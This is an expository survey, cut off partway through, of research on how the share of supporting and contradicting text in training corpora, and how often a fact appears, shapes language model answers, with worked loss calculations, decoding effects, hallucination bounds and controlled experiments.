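# How the balance of supporting and contradicting text in training data shapes language model answers

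## What would it mean for a model's answers to match its training text?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that for current models contains trillions of words, mainly from the web. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from these documents, which sometimes contradict one another. One page gives a date or the cause of a disease, and another denies it or gives a different one. A model trained on both might give each version as often as it appears in the corpus, give only the more common version, or favour versions from some kinds of document over others. Researchers have looked for all of these patterns, both in small models trained on purpose-built corpora and in large ones trained on web text.

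Even carefully edited text contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. They drew 700 facts at random, used a search tool built on a language model to flag 44 as suspect, and confirmed by hand that 23 of those contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. In a larger set of contradictions they collected later, more than half concerned numbers, and 42% of those numbers were off by one. One table dates the creation of a French dukedom 23 years before the true date of 1515. Wikipedia is more carefully edited than most of the web, so the rest of a training corpus probably contradicts itself more often.

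### The basic terms

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a number such as 1,611 can take three. Given the text so far, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, it does this at each position in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows more probable.

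This training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It can still answer questions because the corpus contains many questions followed by answers. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", for example, the token "Charles" is a likely continuation, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is likely. Companies turn base models into assistants by post-training, which is further training on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for correct solutions.

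Training text supports a claim if it asserts the claim or takes it for granted, and contradicts the claim if it denies it or asserts something incompatible with it. The support ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the total number of supporting and contradicting documents, so 70 supporting and 30 contradicting documents give a ratio of 0.7. Documents that neither support nor contradict the claim are not counted.

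### Why the proportions are the natural baseline

Suppose a corpus contains the same context 100 times, followed by token A in 70 cases and token B in 30. Because the context is identical each time, the model must always assign the same probabilities, p to A and 1 − p to B.

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. At each position, as Jurafsky and Martin set out, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing, and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. Averaged over the hundred occasions, the loss is

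L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, or p = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so the loss is lowest at this point, where it is 0.611. A model that hedges evenly, with p = 0.5, does only slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.693. An overconfident model, with p = 0.99, has an average loss of about 1.39, more than twice the minimum. Its loss is only 0.01 on each of the 70 occasions when A follows, but 4.6 on each of the 30 when B does.

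The same argument works for any number of competing answers. Loss is always lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant text, which is called frequency matching. The derivation doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the best value of p is still 0.7 even if B is correct and A is a popular mistake.

Real training only approaches this minimum. Izzo (2026) compared the Pythia models, an open family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, against exact counts from their training corpus in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. Izzo divided the number of times a token followed each context by the number of times the context occurred. In a sample chosen to mix short and long, rare and frequent contexts, the model's probabilities matched these ratios almost perfectly in 20% of cases. The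 best matches were mostly boilerplate from web pages and code, where one continuation nearly always follows.

Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the fit was worst where the continuations in the corpus varied most. In the largest model, the rank correlation between this variety and the size of the misfit was 0.81. One code fragment that comes just before a variable name appears 14,151 times, followed by a great many different names. The model's probabilities for the next name differed from the corpus frequencies by 0.79, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, and were spread even more widely. This counts against exact matching as a description of what networks learn. It is less clear how far the result applies to facts, because choosing among hundreds of variable names is not much like choosing between two dates, and the Pythia models are small by current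 standards.

### From probabilities to answers

How often a model with p = 0.7 answers A also depends on decoding, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Under plain sampling, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so A comes out 70% of the time. Most systems adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At temperature 0.5, the program squares 0.7 and 0.3 to get 0.49 and 0.09, and A's share becomes 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so A comes out every time.

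So one set of weights, with perfectly matched probabilities, can give answer A on 70%, 84% or 100% of occasions. Anyone who sees only greedy answers cannot tell a model at 0.51 from a model at 0.99. To find out whether a model matches frequencies, an experimenter has to read the probabilities themselves or draw many samples at temperature 1. (Whether a probability of this sort amounts to a degree of belief is a separate matter.)

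Greedy decoding can even favour a claim that most of the relevant text contradicts. Suppose 40 documents support A, while the other 60 split evenly among six rival answers. A matched model gives A a probability of 0.4 and each rival 0.1, so greedy decoding always returns A. Krestnikov (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether models prefer correct answers, in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. If half of the text is right and the other half is split among several wrong answers, a model that only copies frequencies will still rank the right answer above any one wrong answer. This ranking looks like a preference for truth, but it results from the split among the wrong answers.

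### Three hypotheses

Frequency matching is the first candidate explanation for how models treat conflicting text. In the 70/30 case, it predicts that a model will give A a probability of 0.7.

The second is majority following, where the model gives the more common answer nearly all the time, whatever its exact share. It gives A a probability close to 1 at 70/30, and would do the same at 55/45. The loss calculation is evidence against this for identical contexts, since a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 incurs a large loss on each B. But networks do not necessarily reach the optimum, and there are theoretical reasons to expect some exaggeration. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommendation systems that use the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and shows that the transformer's way of weighting past items can magnify small differences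 in frequency into disproportionate differences in output. The paper studies shopping and streaming histories, so its result only suggests that the same might happen with facts.

According to the third hypothesis, the model weighs text by its reliability. Clues to a document's reliability include its layout, spelling and named publisher, and whether its other statements fit the rest of the corpus. If the model uses such clues, its answer can't be predicted from the 70/30 split alone. For example, if each document for B counted three times as much as each document for A, the probability of A would be 70/(70 + 90), or about 0.44, and greedy decoding would return B.

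| Hypothesis | Probability of A at 70/30 | Probability of A at 55/45 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 0.70 | 0.55 | Any change in the ratio |
| Majority following | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Only a change in which answer is commoner |
| Weighing by reliability | Above or below 0.70, depending on who says what | Likewise | A change of source or style, even at a fixed ratio |

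Training on prediction alone can produce something like a judgement of reliability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains this with a calculation. In its simplified corpus, a fixed share of passages state the correct attribute of a thing and the rest state one picked at random. A model that cannot tell the two sorts of passage apart does best by matching the overall proportions. If it can tell them apart and has memorised the facts, it predicts the truthful passages with no loss and spreads its probability evenly over the possible attributes in the others. When there are many possible attributes and 70% of passages are truthful, this lowers the average loss by close to 0.611 per prediction. The same amount of loss remained at p = 0.7 in the example above, where it was unavoidable only because nothing in the context separated the 70 occasions from the 30.

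The training loss therefore rewards a model for telling reliable text from unreliable text, because doing so helps it predict both kinds. But predicting unreliable text correctly means continuing an unreliable document in an unreliable way. Whether the model gives a reliable answer to a plain question depends on which documents the question resembles.

Different hypotheses can also hold at different stages of training. A base model might match the frequencies in its training text while the assistant built from it favors the majority answer more strongly, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary pretraining should produce well-matched probabilities and that reinforcement learning can disrupt the match.

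### A share of which text?

The example with a hundred identical contexts was a simplification. Izzo notes that in real corpora, a string of 20 or more tokens seldom occurs twice unless somebody has copied a longer passage. A user's question, together with the conversation before it, will usually not appear in the corpus at all. There are then no continuations to count, so the derivation does not predict the model's answer. The model has to generalise from contexts that differ in wording, speaker and genre, and the loss does not determine how much each of them should count.

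Izzo's data show this pooling. When an ordinary phrase occurred only once or twice in the corpus, the models mostly did not reproduce the continuation that had followed it. They instead spread their probability over many plausible continuations, as related text would suggest.

This makes "the share of the relevant text" ambiguous. If 60 of the 100 documents are news stories that all give A, and the other 40 are technical reports, of which 10 give A and 30 give B, the support ratio is still 0.7. But a model that matches frequencies within each genre will give A a probability near 1 when the question reads like a news story and 0.25 when it reads like a technical report. To an observer who knew only the overall ratio, the model would seem to follow the majority in the first case and favor technical sources in the second, though it would be matching frequencies within a genre in both. I know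 of no way to tell these explanations apart without controlling both the documents and the wording of the question.

The speaker matters for the same reason genre does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens a language model to an author who can write a vast range of characters. A physician and a conspiracy theorist would continue the sentence "Vaccines cause" differently, and a good predictor of text has to allow for both. Slight differences in word choice can also lead a model to give a false answer, according to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies.

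Text unrelated to a claim also affects a model's answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to the probability of the input given the output, times the probability of the output on its own. A model that is unsure which answer fits the question should therefore lean towards answers that are common in text generally. They tested this on tasks with only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one counting task with 29 letters, it answered 30, which is more common in print. A model may likewise favour a rival date or height because the number is familiar, and a support ratio would not measure that effect.

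### Two heights for one mountain

Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, has two recorded heights. Older sources give 1,622 metres. An official survey using satellite positioning in 2016 put it at 1,611 metres, but some government websites kept listing the old figure for years. The web contains both figures, and so presumably does any corpus drawn from it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model for completing text, was given the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". After producing "1" and a comma, it assigned a probability of about 75% to "611", about 24% to "622", and 0.13% to the next most likely option, "613". The model had evidently stored both heights and hardly any others. Sampling at temperature 1 would return the outdated height, 1,622, roughly one time in four, while greedy decoding would never return it.

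The wording of a prompt can change how likely a model is to give each version of a fact. When asked only for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, GPT-4o, a later model with heavier post-training, gave the newer figure of 1,611 metres about 99% of the time, and 494 of 500 sampled answers agreed. Adding the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question raised the probability of the old figure, 1,622 metres, from 0.7% to about 68%. The bank balance is irrelevant to the mountain's height, and it probably would not have had this effect if the corpus had contained only one figure. Both figures also appear in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from memory. Its entry *Mount Bartle Frere* gives 1,622 metres, while another entry on the same mountain gives 1,611.

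The mountain example shows that a model can assign unequal probabilities to two incompatible answers, but not where the 75% and 24% came from. A corpus with three pages giving the new height for every one giving the old could produce those figures. So could an evenly divided corpus, if the survey's number carried more weight, or a lopsided one whose proportions the model reproduced only roughly. OpenAI has not published the training text, so nobody outside the company can count the pages.

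## How often must a model see a fact before it can state it?

Models state common facts much more reliably than rare ones, even when no document contradicts either. The support ratio alone can't explain this difference, because an uncontradicted fact has a ratio of 1 whether three documents state it or three million. Researchers can measure the difference when the training text is public, as it is for the Pythia models, trained on the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, trained on Dolma.

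In an influential early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) took questions from existing test sets and counted the training documents that mention the relevant entities (people, places and other named things). Models answered more accurately when the count was higher, and so did worse on the "long tail", the many facts that few documents mention. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) describe the correlation as strong. Newer studies track this correlation through training, across languages and inside the network.

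### Counting a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. Because text can express the same fact in many ways, they count how often the subject and object appear together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, count the documents that contain both. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, require both names in the same sentence and accept known aliases, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes".

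Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, count co-occurrences within training sequences, the fixed-length stretches of text that the network processes at one time. A long document can fill several sequences, so its first and last paragraphs may never appear together. Counts over whole documents are therefore slightly too high, though the two methods agree closely.

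All of these counts contain errors. A report on a football match in Paris counts towards the capital of France if it mentions both names. A sentence count misses "Its capital is Paris", because the country's name is in an earlier sentence. "France" and "Paris" have the same spelling in French and English, so a count for one language includes text in the other. The most important error for the present subject is that a document denying that Paris is the capital counts just as much as one asserting it. Co-occurrence therefore measures how often a model met a pair of names, and only stands in for supporting text when hardly anyone disputes the fact. (Separating the documents for a claim from those against it takes other methods.)

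### Recall and frequency

Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using copies saved at many points in training. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak after 41 billion tokens, had reached 0.95 by 125 billion, and was 0.93 in the last copy, after about 1.7 trillion. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by 209 billion tokens and hardly improved afterwards.

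The correlation of 0.93 applies to groups of facts, so it does not show how well frequency predicts whether a model recalls an individual fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the frequency that best separates recalled facts from the rest in each language. In English it was 108 documents, and this cut-off classified 82% of the facts correctly. The model recalls about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would be almost as accurate. The cut-off therefore does not show that a model needs 108 documents to learn a fact. Of the roughly 215 facts that the cut-off misclassifies, all but seven are facts above it that the model fails to recall.

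The cut-offs for other languages range from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. In Arabic, nearly all the facts that the cut-off misclassifies fall below it, yet the model recalls them correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Many involve relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where a guess is also more likely to be right.

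Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models themselves, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same 5 billion or so tokens of English Wikipedia. Their test builds one sentence for each candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and takes the sentence that the model finds most probable. This is easier than free recall, because the right answer is always among the options. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct choice after x matching sentences:

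P(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns from repetition. It was 0.084 for the smaller of two models built like GPT-2, and 0.120 for the larger of two models built like Llama, a newer design. With these values, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Matching sentences | GPT-2 type, 209 million parameters | Llama type, 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
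| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

Accuracy rises gradually along this curve, by 11 to 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in matching sentences. The 12% at zero comes partly from educated guesses and partly from sentences that the count missed. The curve is too low at the top, since the two models scored 83% and 85% on facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences. But it gives a fair idea of how slowly small models learn rare facts.

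### What size changes

Larger models need fewer repetitions, and they improve mostly on rare facts. Of Christoph and colleagues' Llama-type models, the larger had 32.7% accuracy on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, compared with 29.1% for the smaller. On more frequent facts, the larger model was slightly less accurate, at 85.4% compared with 88.7%.

Smith and colleagues found the same tendency over a much wider range of sizes. They asked 16 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references existed, had the right details and suited the topic. A curve with two inputs, the number of parameters and the number of scholarly works on the topic, explained 60% of the variation in quality, compared with 42% for size alone.

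According to the fitted curve, making a model ten times larger compensates for a literature about 1,600 times smaller. That figure is rough because the number of works comes from a catalogue called OpenAlex, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those works were in each model's training data. A larger literature also has both more papers to remember and more mentions of each one. Comparing how often other papers cite the recalled ones avoids part of this problem. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

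Even very large models do worse on topics that few works cover. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 for references on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 for those on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 works.

Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap. Repetition strengthens one fact's signal, and in a larger network the facts overlap less, so they interfere less with that signal. The data fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues did not test it against others.

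### When a relation becomes linear

Frequency also affects how a network represents facts internally. While processing "Miles Davis plays the", the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset, could turn the activations for any musician into those for the right instrument. They fitted one map for each relation from eight examples, then used it to edit the activations for one subject and checked whether the answer changed as intended, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of the edits worked.

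Relations reached this standard once their subjects and objects had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about 2,000 times for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training were already linear at that stage, so the number of encounters seems to matter more than the length of training. Average co-occurrence correlated with the success of the edits at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subjects or objects alone.

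These thresholds are averages for whole relations, and a model can state a fact correctly even when its relation falls below them. The stars and constellations in the test appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five worked examples, although only 44% of the edits worked. How the model retrieves facts like these is an open question.

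Linear maps can also be used to estimate how often a name appears in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo's linear maps and applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from the Pile. The model estimated the frequency of an object's name to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy instead. A similar method might help with models whose training text is secret, but the estimates for pairs of names, which matter more here, were barely better than a simple average.

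### The same fact in two orders

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo 2, a later version of OLMo, accepted the statement that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but rejected the equivalent statement that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. They chose four relations that hold in both directions: being siblings, being married, sharing a border and being twin towns. They paired names that occur at least 100,000 times in Dolma with names that occur at most 1,000 times, and asked the model whether each fact was true.

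The 32-billion-parameter model recognised 70.9% of 1,005 marriages when the famous spouse was named first and 45.0% when the obscure one was. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. When both names were common, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, not a significant difference. The order of names hardly mattered for borders involving the rarest names, but the model recognised only about 14% of those borders in either order.

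He and colleagues suggest that famous entities are more often the subjects of sentences, so the model is trained on more facts in that order. This is a conjecture, because they counted all mentions of a name and did not check which were subjects. The accuracies also cover only true facts, so a model that was more likely to say yes when a famous name came first would produce the same gap. Ruling this out would require testing the model on false marriages. Either way, the model's answer depends on which name comes first, and a single count for the pair does not capture that.

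### Stored passages and usable facts

A model can reproduce a passage word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation, without being able to answer questions about it, and the reverse is also possible. The two abilities also seem to grow differently with model size. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which verbatim memorisation rose with the logarithm of model size, while memorisation of facts rose in direct proportion to size. Repeated passes over the same facts also helped, but each pass added less than the one before.

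A model should be able to state a fact however the question is worded, but often it can't. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about people and things under different names. The largest Pythia model identified David Guetta as a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It could also fail with the standard name and succeed with another. For the footballer José García Castro it answered "baseball", but for Pepillo II, the same man, it answered "soccer". Changes in spelling or punctuation did much less harm than aliases and abbreviations.

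Nishida and colleagues tested whether text that uses one name for an entity helps a model answer questions that use another. They counted mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to its encyclopedia entry. In the largest Pythia model, an entity's total frequency under all its names was correlated with accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question (partial correlation 0.14). The frequency of that name was also correlated with accuracy in its own right (0.07). So knowledge carries over between names, but incompletely. Both correlations are weak, and they do not show how much a paraphrase in the training text adds compared with an exact copy. Measuring that would require an experiment that keeps the number of documents fixed and varies only their wording.

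### Facts seen once and facts never seen

A corpus leaves out many facts, and researchers can estimate how many from the number it states exactly once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this estimate to show that a base model will make false statements even if every document it learned from is correct. (In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood.) The argument extends one that Kalai and Vempala made in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

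Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one of the 100 million is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was one of those 20 million, in which case the remaining text does not give that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source is much like the one removed, so it also has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the corpus doesn't give. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

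A base model that generates statements about birthdays with the same distribution as the corpus will therefore give birthdays for new people roughly 20% of the time. It can only guess these from 365 possible dates, so it will be wrong in 364 cases out of 365, for an overall error rate of about 19.9%. This estimate is about people who never appeared in the corpus, so it would be the same even if the model gave the correct birthday for all 20 million people whose birthdays appeared once.

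For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears in no other example, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a probability of 1/E and how often those answers occur in the source of the training text. In the example, s is 0.20, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% if δ is zero. With a million training examples, this minimum falls to under 8%, and with ten thousand the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

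Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, for the same reason that it favours frequency matching. But a model doesn't have to stay calibrated, and one that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but have a large δ. The bound therefore limits well-trained base models, and post-training can avoid it by teaching a model to decline to answer.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the errors did not reach 100%. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, false outputs fell by half in some cases.

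Kalai and Vempala pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the argument does not explain invented references, because the titles of books and articles usually appear more than once in training data. The smallest model in the study by Smith and colleagues produced 215 references, only 22 of which were verifiable. A lack of capacity seems a better explanation for the rest than a lack of text.

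Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent a model from making false statements. Their result depends on how much probability the model gives to statements that were not in its training text. Suppose there are a billion such unseen statements and at most a million true statements overall, and the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. Then, with 99% confidence, at least 90% of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. If it produces an unseen statement 5% of the time, it will say something false at least 4.5% of the time. Adding more training text helps only if the model also produces fewer unseen statements.

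The assumption that a model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones is reasonable for birthdays, but much less so for facts that follow from other facts. A model that has learned that a town is in Bavaria can infer that it is in Germany, even if no document states this. Das and Srivastava tested their result only on n-gram models trained on about 2,350 customer reviews, and n-gram models can do very little such inference.

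## When training text conflicts in a controlled experiment, does the model reproduce the ratio?

Counts from real corpora cannot show whether models match the frequencies in their training text, partly because documents that contradict each other usually also differ in style and source. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves. They invent people, places or wrong solutions to problems, decide how many documents will give each answer, and train a model on these documents.

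The cleanest test uses an arbitrary fact, such as which university an invented person attended, because nothing else the model has learned makes one answer more plausible than another. In mathematics, the correct answer follows from rules that also hold for other problems, so a model might favour it even when half of the text is wrong.

### Two universities for one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) generated short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed the university or employer and almost nothing else. For instance, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Each version appeared in one document, so the support ratio was 0.5.

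They continued training four existing models on these 3,000 biographies for 20 or 40 passes. Then they asked about each disputed fact in five wordings and recorded the probability of each answer. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person.

| Model | Mean probability, first version | Mean probability, second version | First version's share of the two | Same fact without a rival |
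|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.65 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.60 |

Frequency matching predicts the near-equal means, but a model would also produce them if it strongly favored the first version for half of the people and the second version for the rest. Two results count against this alternative. In GPT-2 XL, the two answers were the two most probable tokens for at least 76% of the prompts. Each answer was also the more probable one under at least one of the five wordings for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and 65% to 69% in the other models. For many people, then, the model had stored both versions at similar strength, and the wording of the question determined which was more probable.

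When the training text gave two conflicting versions of a fact about a person, the models assigned the two versions a combined probability of 0.69 to 0.85, which was higher than the probability they assigned to a single version with no rival. This is probably because the people with conflicting versions appeared in the training text twice as often.

Pham and colleagues also looked for where in the network the two answers compete. GPT-2 XL processes text through a stack of 48 layers. Using a method called the logit lens, they converted the activations after each layer into the probabilities the model would have produced had it stopped there. The copy trained on conflicting biographies and the copy trained without them narrowed down their predictions at the same pace until the last eight layers. There, the copy without conflicts became more certain still, while the other spread its probability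 over competing answers again. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Interventions pointed to the same part of the network. Transformers have attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. When Pham and colleagues amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given, the output switched to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With conflicting statements about real people and events, it switched in only 48% to 78%. They found no fixed set of heads that settles conflicts in general, and suggest that each stored answer has its own pathway and the output depends on which pathway the prompt activates more strongly. This explanation is tentative because they did not intervene on the other main component of each layer, which earlier research links to the recall of facts.

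### Changing the ratio

An even split between conflicting versions of a fact can't show whether a model matches their frequencies or follows the majority, because there is no majority. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used uneven splits. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and simulated up to 100 writers. Each writer had the correct version of a given fact with a fixed probability, such as 20%, and otherwise a version that named the wrong entity. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs, with an equal number from each writer.

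When Abreu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, the model was right about as often as the writers. Under greedy decoding it did far better. With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

Frequency matching explains both results. For a typical fact, about 20 writers give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so greedy decoding usually returns the right answer, while sampling returns it about one time in five. A model that gave nearly all of the probability to the most common answer would have been right more than 80% of the time under sampling too. The greedy result depends on the writers making independent mistakes. If those 80 had shared one misconception, greedy decoding would have returned it. The accuracies are averages over many facts, so they do not show that, for each fact, the model's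 probability of giving the right answer matched the share of writers who gave it.

In another experiment, the writers wrote less about subjects they knew badly. Suppose 10 of 100 writers know a subject and the other 90 are always wrong about it. If all of them write equally often, the support ratio is 0.1. If each of the 90 writes a fifth as often as each of the 10, the ratio is 10/(10 + 18), or 0.36, and if the 90 write nothing, it is 1. Abreu and colleagues found that greedy accuracy could be high even when each writer knew only a small part of the facts, as long as there were many writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The model learned from the mix of documents, which can differ greatly from the mix of opinions among their writers.

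Some models respond more strongly than others to a change in frequency. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They made one shared fact appear more often with one person and a different shared fact appear more often with the other, and increased this imbalance in five steps. Then they measured how far the model's preference between the two people moved when a question mentioned one person's frequent fact instead of the other's.

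Tong and colleagues found that the preference moved in the expected direction in all three models they tested. Across the full range of the imbalance, it rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, and only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2. These are differences in average log-probability, so they cannot be converted directly into shares. If all three models had matched the frequencies, the increases should have been fairly similar, but the largest was about nine times the smallest. They trained only the last four layers of each model, which might have limited how much some models could learn. Their facts also did not contradict each other, since each shared fact was true of both people.

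Some models can report a ratio that appears in no training document. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips, including flips of coins that came up heads 70% of the time. Afterwards the models could correctly answer whether a coin was biased. GPT-3.5 could not do this when the flips were in its prompt instead. However, the researchers describe this kind of inference as unreliable, and different flip results do not contradict each other as two birthplaces for one person do.

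### How other text shifts the answer

Text that is common in the training data can change a model's answers to questions that the text doesn't address. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on pairs of statements that shared some wording but ended differently. In their English illustration, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The two statements don't conflict, so a model that matched how often each ending follows each exact context would never confuse them.

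The models did confuse the two types of statement. Zhang and colleagues made one type between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The models gave the common ending in place of the rare one more often as this ratio grew, and each doubling added about the same amount to the rate. The rate was also higher in larger models and when the shared wording made up more of the statement. The effect of size is surprising because larger models are otherwise better at recalling rare facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalise more readily from the common pattern.

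The text just before a question matters too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also reports experiments with small transformers, trained on sequences of two facts. With probability ρ, both facts have the correct attribute, and otherwise both have one picked at random from a list of A. A model that ignores the first fact should give the correct attribute in the second a probability of

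ρ + (1 − ρ)/A.

With ρ = 0.8 and 20 attributes, the best prediction gives the correct first attribute a probability of 0.81. The first attribute then indicates which kind of sequence the model is reading. If it is correct, the best prediction gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99, but if it is wrong, only 0.05. The trained networks moved towards this pattern, predicting the correct attribute confidently after a true statement and spreading their probability much more widely after a false one. They memorised the facts first and learned to use the preceding statement later in training.

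Real text contains a weak version of the same signal. In a set of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned had certainly not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that style can also shift answers, using conflicting biographies of fictional people.

### Correct and incorrect mathematics

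To test whether correct answers have an advantage at equal frequency, Krestnikov wrote a program that generates mathematical problems with worked solutions. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, both in the same format. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on this text alone.

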